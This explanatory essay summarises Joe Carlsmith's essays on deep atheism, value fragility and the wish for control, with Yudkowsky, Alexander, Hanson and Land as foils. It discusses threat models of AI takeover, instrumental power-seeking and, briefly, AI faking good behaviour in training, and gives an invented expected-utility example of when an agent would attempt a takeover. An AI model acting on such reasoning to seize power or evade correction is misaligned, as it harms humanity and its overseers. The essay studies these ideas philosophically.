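# Joe Carlsmith's "When 'yang' goes wrong": the dangers of seeking control over the future

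## Background: the essay series and the view of AI risk it answers

*When 'yang' goes wrong* is an essay that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published on 8 January 2024. It is the third of ten in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a human can). In his introduction to the series, Carlsmith says it is about how beings with different values ought to treat each other, and when it is right to seek power or to share it. He describes these questions as old, but expects powerful AI to make people face them in new ways.

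Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. He wrote the series while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. His work there included reports on power-seeking AI and on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, according to Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*. In November 2025 he moved to the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude.

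The essays respond to one way of thinking about AI risk, by which Carlsmith means the danger that AI systems with the wrong goals will kill or disempower humanity. The central figure in this way of thinking is Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who did a great deal to make the danger widely known. In the third essay, Carlsmith nonetheless shares Yudkowsky's atheism and doubts about objective morality, and says that Yudkowsky, among others, first got him worried about AI. He also warns that judging Yudkowsky's philosophy is not the same as judging the danger. Even a fundamentalist Christian or a solipsist has reason to care if a machine kills everyone, and whether machines will do so is a technical and empirical question.

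### The bears, and yin and yang

The series opens with the death of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who spent thirteen summers among the grizzly bears of a national park in Alaska. He filmed the bears, petted them, told the camera that he would die for them, and refused to carry bear spray or fence his camp. In 2003 one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog made the documentary *Grizzly Man* from Treadwell's footage, and says in the narration that he finds no kinship or mercy in the bears' faces, only "the overwhelming indifference of nature".

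Carlsmith tells the story in the first essay, *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, and takes something from both men. He thinks Treadwell was right to look for fellow creatures, and he wishes people would approach AI with more of that spirit. But the bears did not return the feeling, and an AI might not either. He points out that the comparison is loose in one respect, because developers train AI systems to seem human and nobody did this with the bears. A capable AI may understand a person perfectly and have lovely manners but still be dangerous.

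Treadwell's openness is an example of what Carlsmith calls yin, and the electric fence would have been a small piece of yang. He introduces the terms in the second essay, *Deep atheism and AI risk*, where yang means acting, doing and controlling, and yin means receiving, not-doing and letting go. He takes the words from Chinese cosmology but calls his usage "somewhat stipulative", and it leaves out, for instance, the associations with temperature and with light and dark. In an October 2024 lecture on the series at Stanford University, he said more bluntly that he was ignoring some of the traditional connotations. His argument is therefore not an account of Chinese thought and does not depend on getting it right.

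It does depend on a link between yin and trust. Someone who cares about an outcome but does nothing to steer it is trusting whatever else determines it. If those other processes don't deserve that trust, letting go starts to look like negligence.

### Deep atheism

Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to mean a loss of trust in nature as a whole and in intelligence as such. It goes further than ordinary atheism, which he calls "shallow" and which denies that a perfect God exists.

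If a perfect being had made everything, everything in nature would be good in some way, even if the goodness were hidden, and one could trust it without checking. Without such a being, the world might still be good, but anyone who thinks so needs evidence. Carlsmith also argues that, even before looking at the evidence, we should expect most of what an unguided process produces to be neither good nor bad. If goodness is like a sandcastle, it requires a particular arrangement, and shaking a box of sand will almost certainly not produce it. The result will almost certainly not be terrible either, since badness also requires a particular arrangement. He admits that this argument is far from rigorous and that it depends on what one values. Someone who cares only about the absence of suffering, for example, could be quite happy with a random box of sand.

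Yudkowsky's examples from nature include wasps whose larvae eat a living caterpillar from the inside, and old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out. He also cites an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles for small populations and, according to Yudkowsky, the adults began eating eggs and larvae. Carlsmith checked the paper and found that these beetles were on average less cannibalistic than the controls, though Wade does report higher rates in some of the populations. The general point hardly depends on this experiment.

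Moral anti-realism, the view that no moral truth exists independently of what some agent values, counts against the hope that a clever enough AI will work out what is good and then do it. Distrust of nature alone would leave that hope open. In the lecture, Carlsmith contrasts ethics with mathematics, where people expect advanced aliens to reach the same results as humans because both respond to the same structure. For the anti-realist, ethical reflection starts from what one already cares about and works outwards. A person who cares about people may come to ask whether distance in space or time should make a difference. An agent that cares only about paperclips can reflect just as hard, but it will end up asking whether an oddly bent piece of metal counts as a paperclip.

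According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence can go with more or less any goal, and more of it does not by itself bring better values. For example, a chess program does not develop a concern for the poor as it gets better at chess. Carlsmith also gives a rough mechanical reason for the thesis. If having values comes down to a classifier that sorts states of affairs into kinds, with certain kinds linked to behaviour, then a builder could link any kind to behaviour.

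The thesis doesn't require anti-realism, though. Some moral realists hold that reason gives every thinker access to moral truth and moves them to act on it. They should predict that AIs and aliens will adopt the correct ethics, and if they are right, much of the worry goes away. But a realist can also hold that a clever machine would know the moral truth and not care, much as people sometimes accept an argument for giving their money away and then keep it. Carlsmith finds little practical difference between this second position and Yudkowsky's. The thesis depends on the premise that intelligent agents will not converge in what they pursue.

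Yudkowsky is the model case because his distrust goes so far. He grew up with Orthodox Jewish parents, lost his trust in their judgement along with their religion, and came to believe that a person starts to grow as a rationalist at some such break. "You are not safe. Ever," he writes. Carlsmith thinks this view combines a rule for forming beliefs with a separate estimate of how dangerous the world is. The rule is to follow the evidence and never dismiss a possibility because it would be too horrible. (In this one activity the deep atheist is all yin, since the aim is to let the world settle the belief.) A person could follow that rule and find that their parents are sane and their institutions competent. Yudkowsky found otherwise, most painfully when his brother died at nineteen, but careful people can differ about how far to generalise, and constant vigilance does harm too.

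Although nature is indifferent, it produced human beings who care about love and friendship. Yudkowsky trusts those human values, and he fears AI that lacks them.

### Does distrust turn nature into a person?

One might object that deep atheism's distrust of nature is confused, because trust and distrust are attitudes people take towards other people. On this view, to distrust nature is to treat it as a person who could have kept faith but didn't, which makes the deep atheist a disappointed believer. A more thorough atheist would stop treating nature as a person at all. Vinod Goel's chapter on what it means to trust gives this objection some support. Goel compares trusting a friend to come to the airport with trusting a car to brake or the sun to rise, and notes that the cases differ in their object, in the kind of uncertainty, and in consent, since only the friend has agreed to do anything.

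The objection seems right about the word "trust" but wrong about the claim deep atheism makes. Without that word, the claim is that natural processes give no general reason to expect good outcomes unless someone steers them. This is a forecast, like expecting thin ice to break, and it implies no grudge against nature. Yudkowsky, in a passage about his brother's death that Carlsmith quotes, says he would call such a death evil if a mind had permitted it, but that he does not believe the universe is evil. The objection also has little force against the other half of deep atheism, because an AI with its own goals is at least something like an agent and might deceive.

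Carlsmith's tone is still open to a nontrivial objection. He describes nature as a terrible mother with a blank stare, and a reader who accepts that image may stay far more guarded than the forecast warrants. Michael Nielsen (2025) raises a related doubt in *Notes on deep atheism*. He suggests that friendliness and hostility may be parochial notions, a quirk of one evolutionary path, and thinks it would take a great deal of work to turn the question of whether deep atheism is correct into a scientific one. He also notes that the laws of physics look indifferent, yet allow small creatures to understand their surroundings and make parts of them safe through immune systems, courts and armies. The bleak picture leaves this out, and nobody could have taken it for granted. A deep atheist can argue that courts and armies support his view, since people had to build them, but it is harder to argue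 this about the immune system, which nobody built.

### Power and paperclips

Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation of why a very intelligent AI with a goal worthless to humans would be dangerous and not merely useless. It is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Resources and freedom of action help with nearly any goal, and so does staying switched on, since an agent that has been switched off achieves nothing.

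The standard example is the paperclipper, an AI that uses all the power it can get to make paperclips. It could harm people without hating them, because they are made of matter it could turn into paperclips and they might try to shut it down. Carlsmith notes that "paperclips" stands for whatever blank outcome results when nobody steers towards something good.

Carlsmith considers the claim that capable agents converge on seeking power one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk, at least in the version where almost all of them seek it in the bad way. He sees the possibility that this claim is false as a key source of hope. An agent that can get most of what it wants from a few resources gains little by conquest, and an agent whose goal has a deadline has no use for power after it passes. Being willing to accept power that comes without any costs, including ethical ones, is also very different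 from plotting to become dictator. Carlsmith still calls the risk disturbingly substantial.

### The fragility of value

Even if a mind could have any goal, it doesn't follow that its makers will fail to give it a decent one. They might well succeed if a nearly right goal were good enough. The fragility of value is the claim that a nearly right goal is not good enough, because extreme pursuit of slightly wrong values leads to a future with almost nothing of worth.

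Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* is the classic statement of the view that any future without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". His examples, which Carlsmith discusses in the fifth essay, *An even deeper atheism*, each remove one ingredient of human values. Without boredom, the future might consist of a single perfect experience repeated endlessly. Without contact with reality, people might spend their lives inside machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, there might be a kind of flourishing that nobody experiences. The researcher Katja Grace has remarked that these are rather special cases of getting values slightly wrong.

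Carlsmith's more general argument uses "extremal Goodhart". Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. The extremal version concerns what happens when they push the measure as far as it will go. Over the options within ordinary reach, a slightly wrong utility function rises and falls with the true one, which ranks outcomes correctly. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where this correlation breaks down. The fact that an outcome scores highest on the wrong function then gives no information about its true value, so the best guess is the average true value of an outcome picked at random. If a random arrangement of matter has a value of about zero, the expected value of the optimiser's chosen outcome is also about zero.

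Suppose, in an invented example that is not Carlsmith's, that true value is happiness times contact with reality, V = H × C, but an optimiser scores only H. In ordinary life it has three options, (4,4), (5,5) and (6,5), written as (H, C), with true values of 16, 25 and 30. The options with more happiness also have more true value, so the optimiser picks the best one and its makers notice nothing wrong. If it can instead split 20 points between H and C in any way, it picks (20,0), which has a true value of 0, although (10,10) would have a true value of 100.

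The example is harsher than the argument it illustrates. A random split would have a true value of about 67 on average, out of a possible 100. The optimiser does much worse because happiness and contact compete for the same points here. The example also relies on an error that happens to suit the argument. If the optimiser wrongly maximised H² × C instead, it would choose roughly (13.3, 6.7), with a true value of about 89. But if it maximised a simple sum in which contact counts nine tenths as much as happiness, it would choose (20,0) again, with a true value of zero. Both errors could be called "slightly wrong", and the general argument doesn't establish which of them a real AI would resemble.

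Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, and in a later essay he sets out several ways fragility might fail or matter less. Some value systems are not fragile with respect to each other. For example, an agent that wants only for at least one paperclip to exist will be content in the paperclipper's universe. An agent that gives some weight to others' values may also satisfy them along with its own, provided they don't demand too much. The argument also depends on extreme optimisation. An AI with slightly flawed concepts of helpfulness and honesty might behave much as its makers hoped in all the familiar cases, and it is an open question whether sophisticated agents must go so far beyond those cases.

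Agents who differ a little today might arrive at the same values after enough reflection, in which case value fragility could be true without dividing them. Carlsmith guesses that small variations on one person would often converge this way. The question is pressing because extremal Goodhart isn't limited to machines and might set humans against each other too.

The fragility of value mainly concerns how good the future would be if an AI had seized power, so it also doesn't show that an AI would try to. If takeover is very easy, an AI might attempt it for a tiny improvement, whether or not value is fragile. If takeover is hard and might fail, fragility gives the AI more reason to try. An AI with slightly different values would think as little of a future optimised by humans as humans would think of one optimised by the AI, so it would have more to gain from the attempt. Humans who expect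 someone to optimise the future to the limit can reason the same way and conclude that they had better be in control themselves.

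## The essay of 8 January 2024: from mistrust to the wish for control

*When 'yang' goes wrong* is about the thought that you had better be in control yourself. In his summary at the start of the next essay, Carlsmith says that deep atheism can prompt a wish for extreme control over the universe, and that both the humans and the AIs in Yudkowsky's story have this wish. He calls it the aspiration to become God, or at least as godlike as possible. He thinks many of the old reasons to be wary of this aspiration still apply even for people who don't believe in God.

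### Moloch and the Gardener

The essay's first example is *Meditations on Moloch*, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published in 2014. It is one of the best-known texts among the rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice, and Alexander uses the name for uncoordinated competition.

When several parties compete, one of them may find that it can get ahead by giving up something it values. The others then have to do the same or lose. They all end up about where they were relative to each other, but without the thing they gave up. One of Alexander's examples is an island where rats multiply until food runs short. Rats that stop making art have more time to look for food, so more of them survive, and after some generations no rat makes art. In an arms race, each country likewise pays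 for missiles because its neighbours do.

Alexander gives several reasons why life has not become as grim as this mechanism would suggest. Resources are not always scarce, and even a cruel slave-owner has to let slaves sleep so they can work. Companies and politicians win partly by giving people what they want. People also coordinate through laws and customs. Alexander expects technology to erode these protections. A robot needs no sleep, and a company that employs only robots has no workers to keep happy. Technology could also help people coordinate, but he doesn't expect this to be nearly enough. He thinks coordinating with a superintelligence would be useless, since it would hold most of the power. He concludes that human values will survive only under "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", by which he means a superintelligent AI on humanity's side.

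Carlsmith sees a deeper atheism in Alexander's suspicion of competition. Someone who has stopped trusting God and nature may still trust evolution or free markets to produce good outcomes. Alexander thinks that trust is misplaced too, because competition selects for power, which is not the same as goodness. In his Stanford lecture, Carlsmith considers widening the definition of deep atheism to include this suspicion.

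Alexander recognizes that a Gardener could be dangerous. With a central authority, he writes, "you risk Stalin", and without one you are stuck in every trap that competition can produce. He calls this a really hard problem, but by the end of the piece, in Carlsmith's reading, he has sided with central authority and will accept a substantial risk of Stalin. Yudkowsky often seems willing to do the same. He thinks that someone must use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and anyone able to do that would have the power to do much else.

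The Gardener would be a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would count, but so would a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that enough people enforced on everyone else. They share the advantage of being able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble to colonise space.

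The danger is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Today a country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its neighbours, and its people can leave or see that life is better elsewhere. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other country to move to or compare with. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable.

His definition allows something much more modest than a Gardener. He imagines a superintelligent singleton that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. Escaping Moloch requires only an authority that can stop ruinous races, so the argument from competition supports a limited authority more than it supports Alexander's Gardener, who would also arrange everything else for the best. But an authority strong enough to stop every such race on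 Earth might not stay limited.

Another problem is that rulers still have to compete. Alexander describes a monarch as someone who has permanently won and therefore has no bad incentives, but real monarchs have had to keep generals and officials loyal and fend off rivals, and so did Stalin. A superintelligent machine might have no rivals, but then nobody could correct it if its makers had got its values wrong.

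Carlsmith's other doubts are mostly empirical. He is unsure how much of a handicap goodness is in a competition, or how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate without a ruler. Yudkowsky generally expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid these traps. Alexander isn't entirely pessimistic either, since he hints that goodness has some mysterious power of its own.

The case for frightening levels of control is strongest in what Bostrom calls a "vulnerable world", where, once technology reaches a certain level, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot police people closely enough to ensure near-perfect obedience to the law, no global body can solve coordination problems, many actors are largely selfish, and a few would like to kill everyone. Carlsmith treats this as a special case, because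 it assumes from the start that catastrophe follows unless somebody takes more control. He asks whether the wish for a Gardener already follows from a sufficiently deep atheism.

Carlsmith does not say which risks of tyranny are worth taking, or in response to which threats, though he calls this a question "to really not get wrong". He says only that building bioweapons in one's basement should be illegal and that regulating nuclear weapons is fine. If the logic behind those rules extends to AI, he would accept it there too.

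### Hearts and power

Alexander wants humans, or something that respects humans, to rule the universe, but he doesn't expect anyone to offer him the job. An ordinary reason not to want the job yourself is that someone else would do it better. In Carlsmith's example, Lincoln is wiser than you, so perhaps Lincoln should be president.

This reason gets weaker in the future that Yudkowsky describes. He expects that an AI could improve itself very quickly to godlike intelligence (rationalists call this "foom") while keeping its values intact. If an AI can do this, perhaps a person can too. You and Lincoln could then both raise your intelligence, expertise and wisdom as far as they will go. Neither of you would then be wiser than the other, and you would differ mainly in what you care about. You would presumably trust your own values more than his, so you would want to be president yourself.

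Carlsmith calls what an agent cares about its "heart", and everything that helps it get its way, including intelligence, its "oomph". In the simplified version of Yudkowsky's view, an agent is just a heart with some amount of oomph, and once sufficiently smart agents arrive, history is a competition between hearts for power. They fight and trade, perhaps some merge, and many die. None of them is objectively right, and probably one of them, or some group, wins. Carlsmith points out that even a true abstraction can hide what is at stake, as when someone describes torture as atoms moving around. He doesn't claim that the simplified view is false.

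The argument about Lincoln depends on several things going well. Carlsmith notes that Lincoln might have more resources for improving himself, or be better at it. You would also have to solve a version of the alignment problem (how to give a powerful mind the values one intends) to keep your heart intact while everything else about you changes. Carlsmith mentions that an AI might fail at this too.

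Someone who takes office planning to become wise later must also decide, while still foolish, how to become wise, and Lincoln might make that decision better. Wisdom also probably doesn't separate so neatly from values. Much of what people look for in a wise ruler is restraint and a willingness to hear that one is wrong. If those traits belong to the heart, you and Lincoln may differ in the respect that made him the better choice. If they belong to the oomph, you would have to want them enough to add them. So asking whose heart is most like yours is not quite the same as asking who should rule.

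### The symmetry problem

Carlsmith argues that on the picture of hearts and power, smart enough agents seek power by default, and that includes us. Yudkowsky says that he wants to "eat the galaxies" himself, to fill them with "sapient and sentient life that looks about itself with wonder". Most people would probably say that a paperclipper is bad because it is voracious, wants to rule the universe, and would use everything in it for its own purposes. They might have Stalin in mind. Since these traits are not special defects of the AI on this picture, the complaint against it can only be that it has the wrong heart.

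A reader's summary, *1-page outline of Carlsmith's otherness and control series*, concludes that if the AIs are bad because they are "not us", it seems that Stalin or the paperclippers could use the same justification.

One possible answer to the symmetry problem is that the difference in values is enough. A surgeon and a murderer both cut people open, and nobody thinks this makes surgery suspect. It matters a great deal whether the galaxies fill with happy people or with paperclips, and the symmetry doesn't show otherwise. But people generally agree on what surgery is for, and the patient has usually consented. In a struggle over the universe, everyone competing for control approves of their own values. Someone who says "My values are the good ones" may be right, but saying so gives everyone else no reason to let that person take over.

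A better answer is to judge the agents by what they do to get power. Carlsmith grants in the essay that good humans put ethical limits on their own grabbiness, and adds in the lecture that a paperclipper which kills everyone, steals and overthrows governments is acting unethically whatever it later does with the universe. We can therefore object to the AI's conduct whatever its goal, but only if we accept the same limits ourselves. Someone who would do all of this for the sake of a happier universe can't object to the AI's methods and can only regret that it won.

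Carlsmith warns against concluding that AI risk is unreal just because people could use it to justify something frightening. He says he would like there to be a perfectly good God underneath everything, but he doesn't think there is one. Other claims may also be true or false regardless of what we'd like.

### Why people distrust those who seek power

Many people are suspicious of Bob as soon as they hear that he is seeking power. If every agent seeks power, this news shouldn't worry them until they know what Bob wants. But Carlsmith thinks they have reasons for suspicion that are hard to see if one thinks only about hearts and power.

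Some warnings against seeking control come from failed attempts at it. People have tried to plan economies, design perfect cities, alter ecosystems and fix their partners, and have learned that they should have left more alone. Transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology, can reply that these planners were too ignorant or too weak, and that this will change. Carlsmith reports talk that planned economies may be worth considering again, and that maybe the communists just needed better AIs. He compares this with the prayer used by Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for serenity to accept the things one cannot change, though there are fewer such things as people gain power.

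Other reasons concern motives, and greater intelligence does not obviously remove them. Many people want status and money for their own sake, so there is reason to doubt them when they say they want power to do good. People also rationalise, and power corrupts them. Carlsmith thinks the tyrannies of the twentieth century alone are a lesson that needs "extreme learning". Partly in response to such lessons, societies developed traditions of pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances. Suspicion of people who seek power may be much older than these traditions. Carlsmith finds it plausible that early humans killed power-seeking bullies and that this helped to shape our moral psychology. He thanks the researcher Carl Shulman for discussion of this point.

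Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it on a large scale, often face this suspicion, and they answer that their goal is to do good. Carlsmith believes that most of them are sincere, but he remarks that sincerity can be scary too, and that the people who distrusted them deserve some credit.

A less flattering explanation, which Carlsmith connects with Nietzsche, is that people may disapprove of power mainly when somebody else, such as Bob, has it. This explanation looks more tempting if Bob is a paperclipper without feelings, since the history of human oppression then seems less relevant.

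It can't be the whole explanation, because people also limit the power of leaders they like, and a majority that writes a bill of rights limits its own power. Still, the case of the alien Bob shows that the lessons don't apply equally strongly in every case. They come from experience with human beings, who envy, flatter themselves and enjoy being obeyed. An AI might have none of these weaknesses, or worse ones that nobody has seen yet. The lessons apply most directly to the humans who would use AI to take control of the future, and they would apply even if those humans had excellent reasons to fear an AI doing it first.

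### Nietzsche, Land and the accelerationists

Carlsmith says he hasn't read much Nietzsche, but he finds the resemblance to the simplified Yudkowskian picture hard to miss. In *The Will to Power*, Nietzsche writes that every specific body "strives to become master over all space". It keeps running into other bodies trying to do the same, and comes to an arrangement with those sufficiently related to it, so that they can "conspire together for power". With agents in place of bodies and similar values in place of relatedness, this is close to the competition between hearts.

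Nietzsche and Yudkowsky differ on what power is for. Nietzsche says in *Beyond Good and Evil* that life itself is will to power. Yudkowsky wants human beings to have power so that they can protect and create what they care about, and he accepts ethical limits on how they get it. But Carlsmith notes a worry, which follows from Alexander's argument, that prolonged competition may favour agents that want power for its own sake over agents that want it only as a means.

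Carlsmith finds a closer match to Nietzsche's enthusiasm among the accelerationists, who want technology and markets to develop faster. Most of them hold fairly ordinary views. They may think that growth is generally good and have seen no convincing argument for expecting catastrophe, or they may expect free competition to produce a flourishing future in which humans survive. Whether they are right depends on where our economy would go if nobody held it back.

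The philosopher Nick Land, one of the movement's sources, goes much further. According to Carlsmith, Land has written with excitement about AIs wiping out humans, and he sides with Moloch against the god who stands for human values in Alexander's essay. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know Land's work deeply, allows that one might read him simply as a nihilist, and thinks very few accelerationists would go as far as Land. But he sees enough of "might makes right" in this writing to make the obvious objection that the strong may put people in prison camps and ovens. He adds that strength might not even look impressive, since it could take the form of grey goo, a mass of tiny self-copying machines that eats everything.

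Carlsmith thinks casual admirers of Land often confuse the prediction that strength will lead to good things with the value judgement that strength is good wherever it leads. He suggests asking such a person what follows if the Nazis turn out to be strong. Someone who values strength only for its results should answer that strength would then be bad, but he tends to hear that the Nazis won't be strong. He has some sympathy with the prediction, because he thinks strength does favour goodness in various ways, but someone who only defends the prediction has not said what they would do if it failed.

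A similar confusion turns up in talk about the "thermodynamic will of the universe". Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous founder of the e/acc movement, has described life as "a sort of fire that seeks out free energy", and says that the universe wants more entropy, which living things are good at producing. This may or may not be a useful physical account of how life tends to develop, but Carlsmith objects to taking moral guidance from it. He replies that if the aim is to be on the winning side, the eventual winner is probably empty space and random noise, which will come about without our help. He calls this a failure to be atheist enough, because the accelerationist trusts a natural process to want what we want, much as Treadwell trusted the bears.

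The deep atheist has a good answer to Land, which is that nobody should worship power wherever it leads. But that doesn't make power safe with people who want it for a good purpose, and Stalin's admirers also thought his purpose was good.

### Does mistrust lead to total control?

In the lecture, Carlsmith explains how deep atheism leads to the wish for control. On this reasoning, unguided processes can't be relied on to produce good outcomes, so someone has to steer. Agents with different values would steer toward different outcomes. The agent whose values are most like yours is you, and Carlsmith adds that you may not even know the other people.

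The reasoning from mistrust to the wish for control has two large gaps. First, if every product of nature deserves distrust, then so do you and your judgement about your own values. A person who took this seriously might want power divided rather than held by any one person, including themselves. Second, the reasoning moves from needing to steer some things to wanting to steer everything. That step works only if more control is worth having however much one already has, and worth what it takes to get.

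The second gap matters most for AI, and it is why Carlsmith counts the claim that AIs will converge on dangerous power-seeking among the weaker parts of the case. He jokes that you can't fetch the coffee if you're not dictator of the universe, then corrects himself to say that you can't fetch it *maximally hard*. Whether an AI would want to take over depends in part on whether it pursues its goals that hard.

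An example with invented numbers, not taken from the essay, illustrates how much difference this makes. An agent can either keep 1 unit of resources for certain or attempt a takeover that has a 10% chance of bringing it 1,000 units and otherwise leaves it with nothing. For a hungry agent, whose utility equals its resources *r*, the attempt has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, against 1 for staying put, so it attempts the takeover. An easily satisfied agent has utility *r*/(1 + *r*), which starts at 0 and approaches but never reaches 1, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. For this agent, staying put has a utility of 1/2 and the attempt has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1,000/1,001, or about 0.1, so it stays put.

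The hungry agent would go ahead at any chance better than one in a thousand, while the satisfied agent would need slightly better than even odds. An agent like the satisfied one is much safer when it has something to lose. If both agents already held 10 units, the hungry one would need a chance of more than 1% and the satisfied one more than 91%.

Diminishing returns don't make an agent safe in every case. If the takeover had a 90% chance of success, it would be worth about 0.9 to the satisfied agent with 1 unit, and the agent would go ahead. This matters because Yudkowsky expects taking over to be very easy for a superintelligent AI. Diminishing returns are therefore most reassuring when the AI is not yet overwhelmingly strong. But an agent with an ethical constraint against taking what belongs to others would refuse whether its chance of success was 10% or 90%.

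Carlsmith points out in a footnote that his other exception, goals with a time limit, has a loophole. An agent that cares only about this week may still build a successor that cares about all of the future, and so may an agent with modest needs.

Yudkowsky accepts that someone could in principle build an agent without the drive to maximise, just as one could build a machine that believes 222 + 222 = 555. But he thinks the drive comes so naturally to very capable minds that it will appear unless the builders are far more skilled than he expects. Carlsmith sets aside how likely the drive is to appear and examines the reasoning that would motivate an agent that had it.

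That reasoning also depends on what agents expect of each other. The *1-page outline* tentatively suggests a vicious circle in which people make a world of conflict slightly more likely by expecting it. In the invented example, if the satisfied agent comes to believe that humans will take its 1 unit away, staying put is worth nothing to it, and even a 10% chance becomes worth taking. Humans who believe that an AI will take everything are in the same position.

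Carlsmith ends the essay still sympathetic to much of Yudkowsky's basic story. But because humans in that story so closely resemble the paperclippers they fear, he wants people to worry about human control as they would about any other bid for too much power. He also wants them to give yin its due, though he does not yet say how much that is. The next essay begins with the economist Robin Hanson, who accuses those who worry about AI of wanting too much control over the values of the future.

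## Later in January 2024: deciding the values of future generations

Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it. In his view, they hear that machines may become very capable and very different from us, and react with a general fear of difference. He thinks "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong for this reaction. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, attributes the attitude partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which grows because we know so little about what future AIs will be like.

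Hanson's main argument, in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), is that even without AI, "our default future was never going to be aligned". Human cultures can vary enormously, and over the last hundred thousand years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants would then have values very unlike ours, perhaps within our lifetimes, and they would be more powerful than we are. He asks whether it can matter so much that some descendants come from "metal and math" and others from sex and parenting.

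### Would the Greeks have minded?

In the fourth essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith answers that some differences justify fear. For example, it isn't bigoted for people to keep someone who likes murder away from their babies. Yudkowsky and those who think like him don't object to silicon minds as such, and they generally care about the welfare of any that can be happy.

Hanson expects AIs to be less alien than people fear, because developers will shape them to fit human roles and the law will restrain them much as it restrains us. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, because an AI can fit into the economy without sharing human values, and laws against killing humans may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power. Hanson had already granted part of this. He thinks a single AI that suddenly took over would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans than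 a whole world that changed gradually, and even in the gradual case he calls the hope of a peaceful retirement "far from assured".

The point about descendants interests Carlsmith more. If Hanson is right that future humans will drift until they are like paperclippers to us, anyone who cares about the future seems to have a reason to want more control over it. But Hanson wants less control, and he asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves.

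Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the Greeks, rather than we, would be glad on reflection that they left our values alone. Almost anyone who exists is glad that nobody arranged for someone with different values to exist instead. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad of this, if we created them by some horrible mistake. Perhaps the Greeks would be glad too. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own lights. But Hanson denies that reason had much to do with how values changed, which suggests that the Greeks would be horrified by us however long they reflected. In that case, their example gives us no reason to accept a future that would horrify us in the same way. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified they would be.

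The test is hard to apply in advance. Aristotle was confident that some people were slaves by nature, and he couldn't know what he would conclude after hearing an argument he had never heard. If he had had the power to fix the values of later centuries, he might well have included his view of slavery. Carlsmith says that keeping future people from becoming paperclippers doesn't require locking in today's particular values, and that one should leave room for moral progress. But people living through a change in values may not be able to tell whether it is progress or mere drift.

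A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought it missed part of Hanson's case. Smart people could band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they don't see themselves as a group with common interests. AIs might have equally diverse aims, and future power struggles might not be between AIs and humans. In a discussion of Hanson's *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?*, another commenter pointed to European colonisers, who ganged up on native peoples even while fighting each other. So the lack of a permanent alliance among AIs makes some takeover scenarios less likely, but it protects humans only if some AIs have a reason to side with humans.

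### Trusting nobody else

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the fragility of value to people. Some of his friends have ethics that would allow two futures Yudkowsky considers ruined, one without boredom and one without contact with reality. If they kept those views after reflection, they would be paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky.

Alexander compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track before diverging. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But if they took their views to the extreme, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers would spend all their time singing praises inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone. Even similar systems can diverge, since a classical utilitarian wants as much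 happiness as possible, while a negative utilitarian wants only to reduce suffering.

More thinking might not make their values converge again if, as anti-realists hold, each can only reflect from what it already values. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares expects the first AI minds to be a mess of kludges, whose final goals depend on the details of how they sort themselves out. Carlsmith says human minds look much like this too.

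Someone who followed this reasoning fully would trust only their own heart with ultimate power, and only as it is now, since even reading a book or falling in love tomorrow would change it slightly. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. It assumes that nearly all smart agents seek power, that somebody will optimise the future to the limit, that slightly wrong values then ruin it, and that nothing beyond an agent's starting point guides its reflection. Carlsmith thinks one can question or complicate all of these assumptions, and he expects that a great many humans, given such power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But he says that human convergence after reflection is a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

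People's values may not need to converge. One reader imagined a world where each person wants tasty food and doesn't care whether others starve. Each of them would make a terrible dictator for the rest, but they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. People also want things *for* each other, and a woman who wants her brother to get what he wants doesn't need to share his tastes. Another reader doubted that even the present self deserves such trust, since people reflect well only among equals who can tell them they are wrong, and a dictator of the universe would have no equals.

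### Lewis on the conditioners

The seventh essay, *On the abolition of man*, discusses an older version of the worry, from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1944). Lewis was a literary scholar and Christian writer, and the book consists of three lectures he gave for the University of Durham in 1943.

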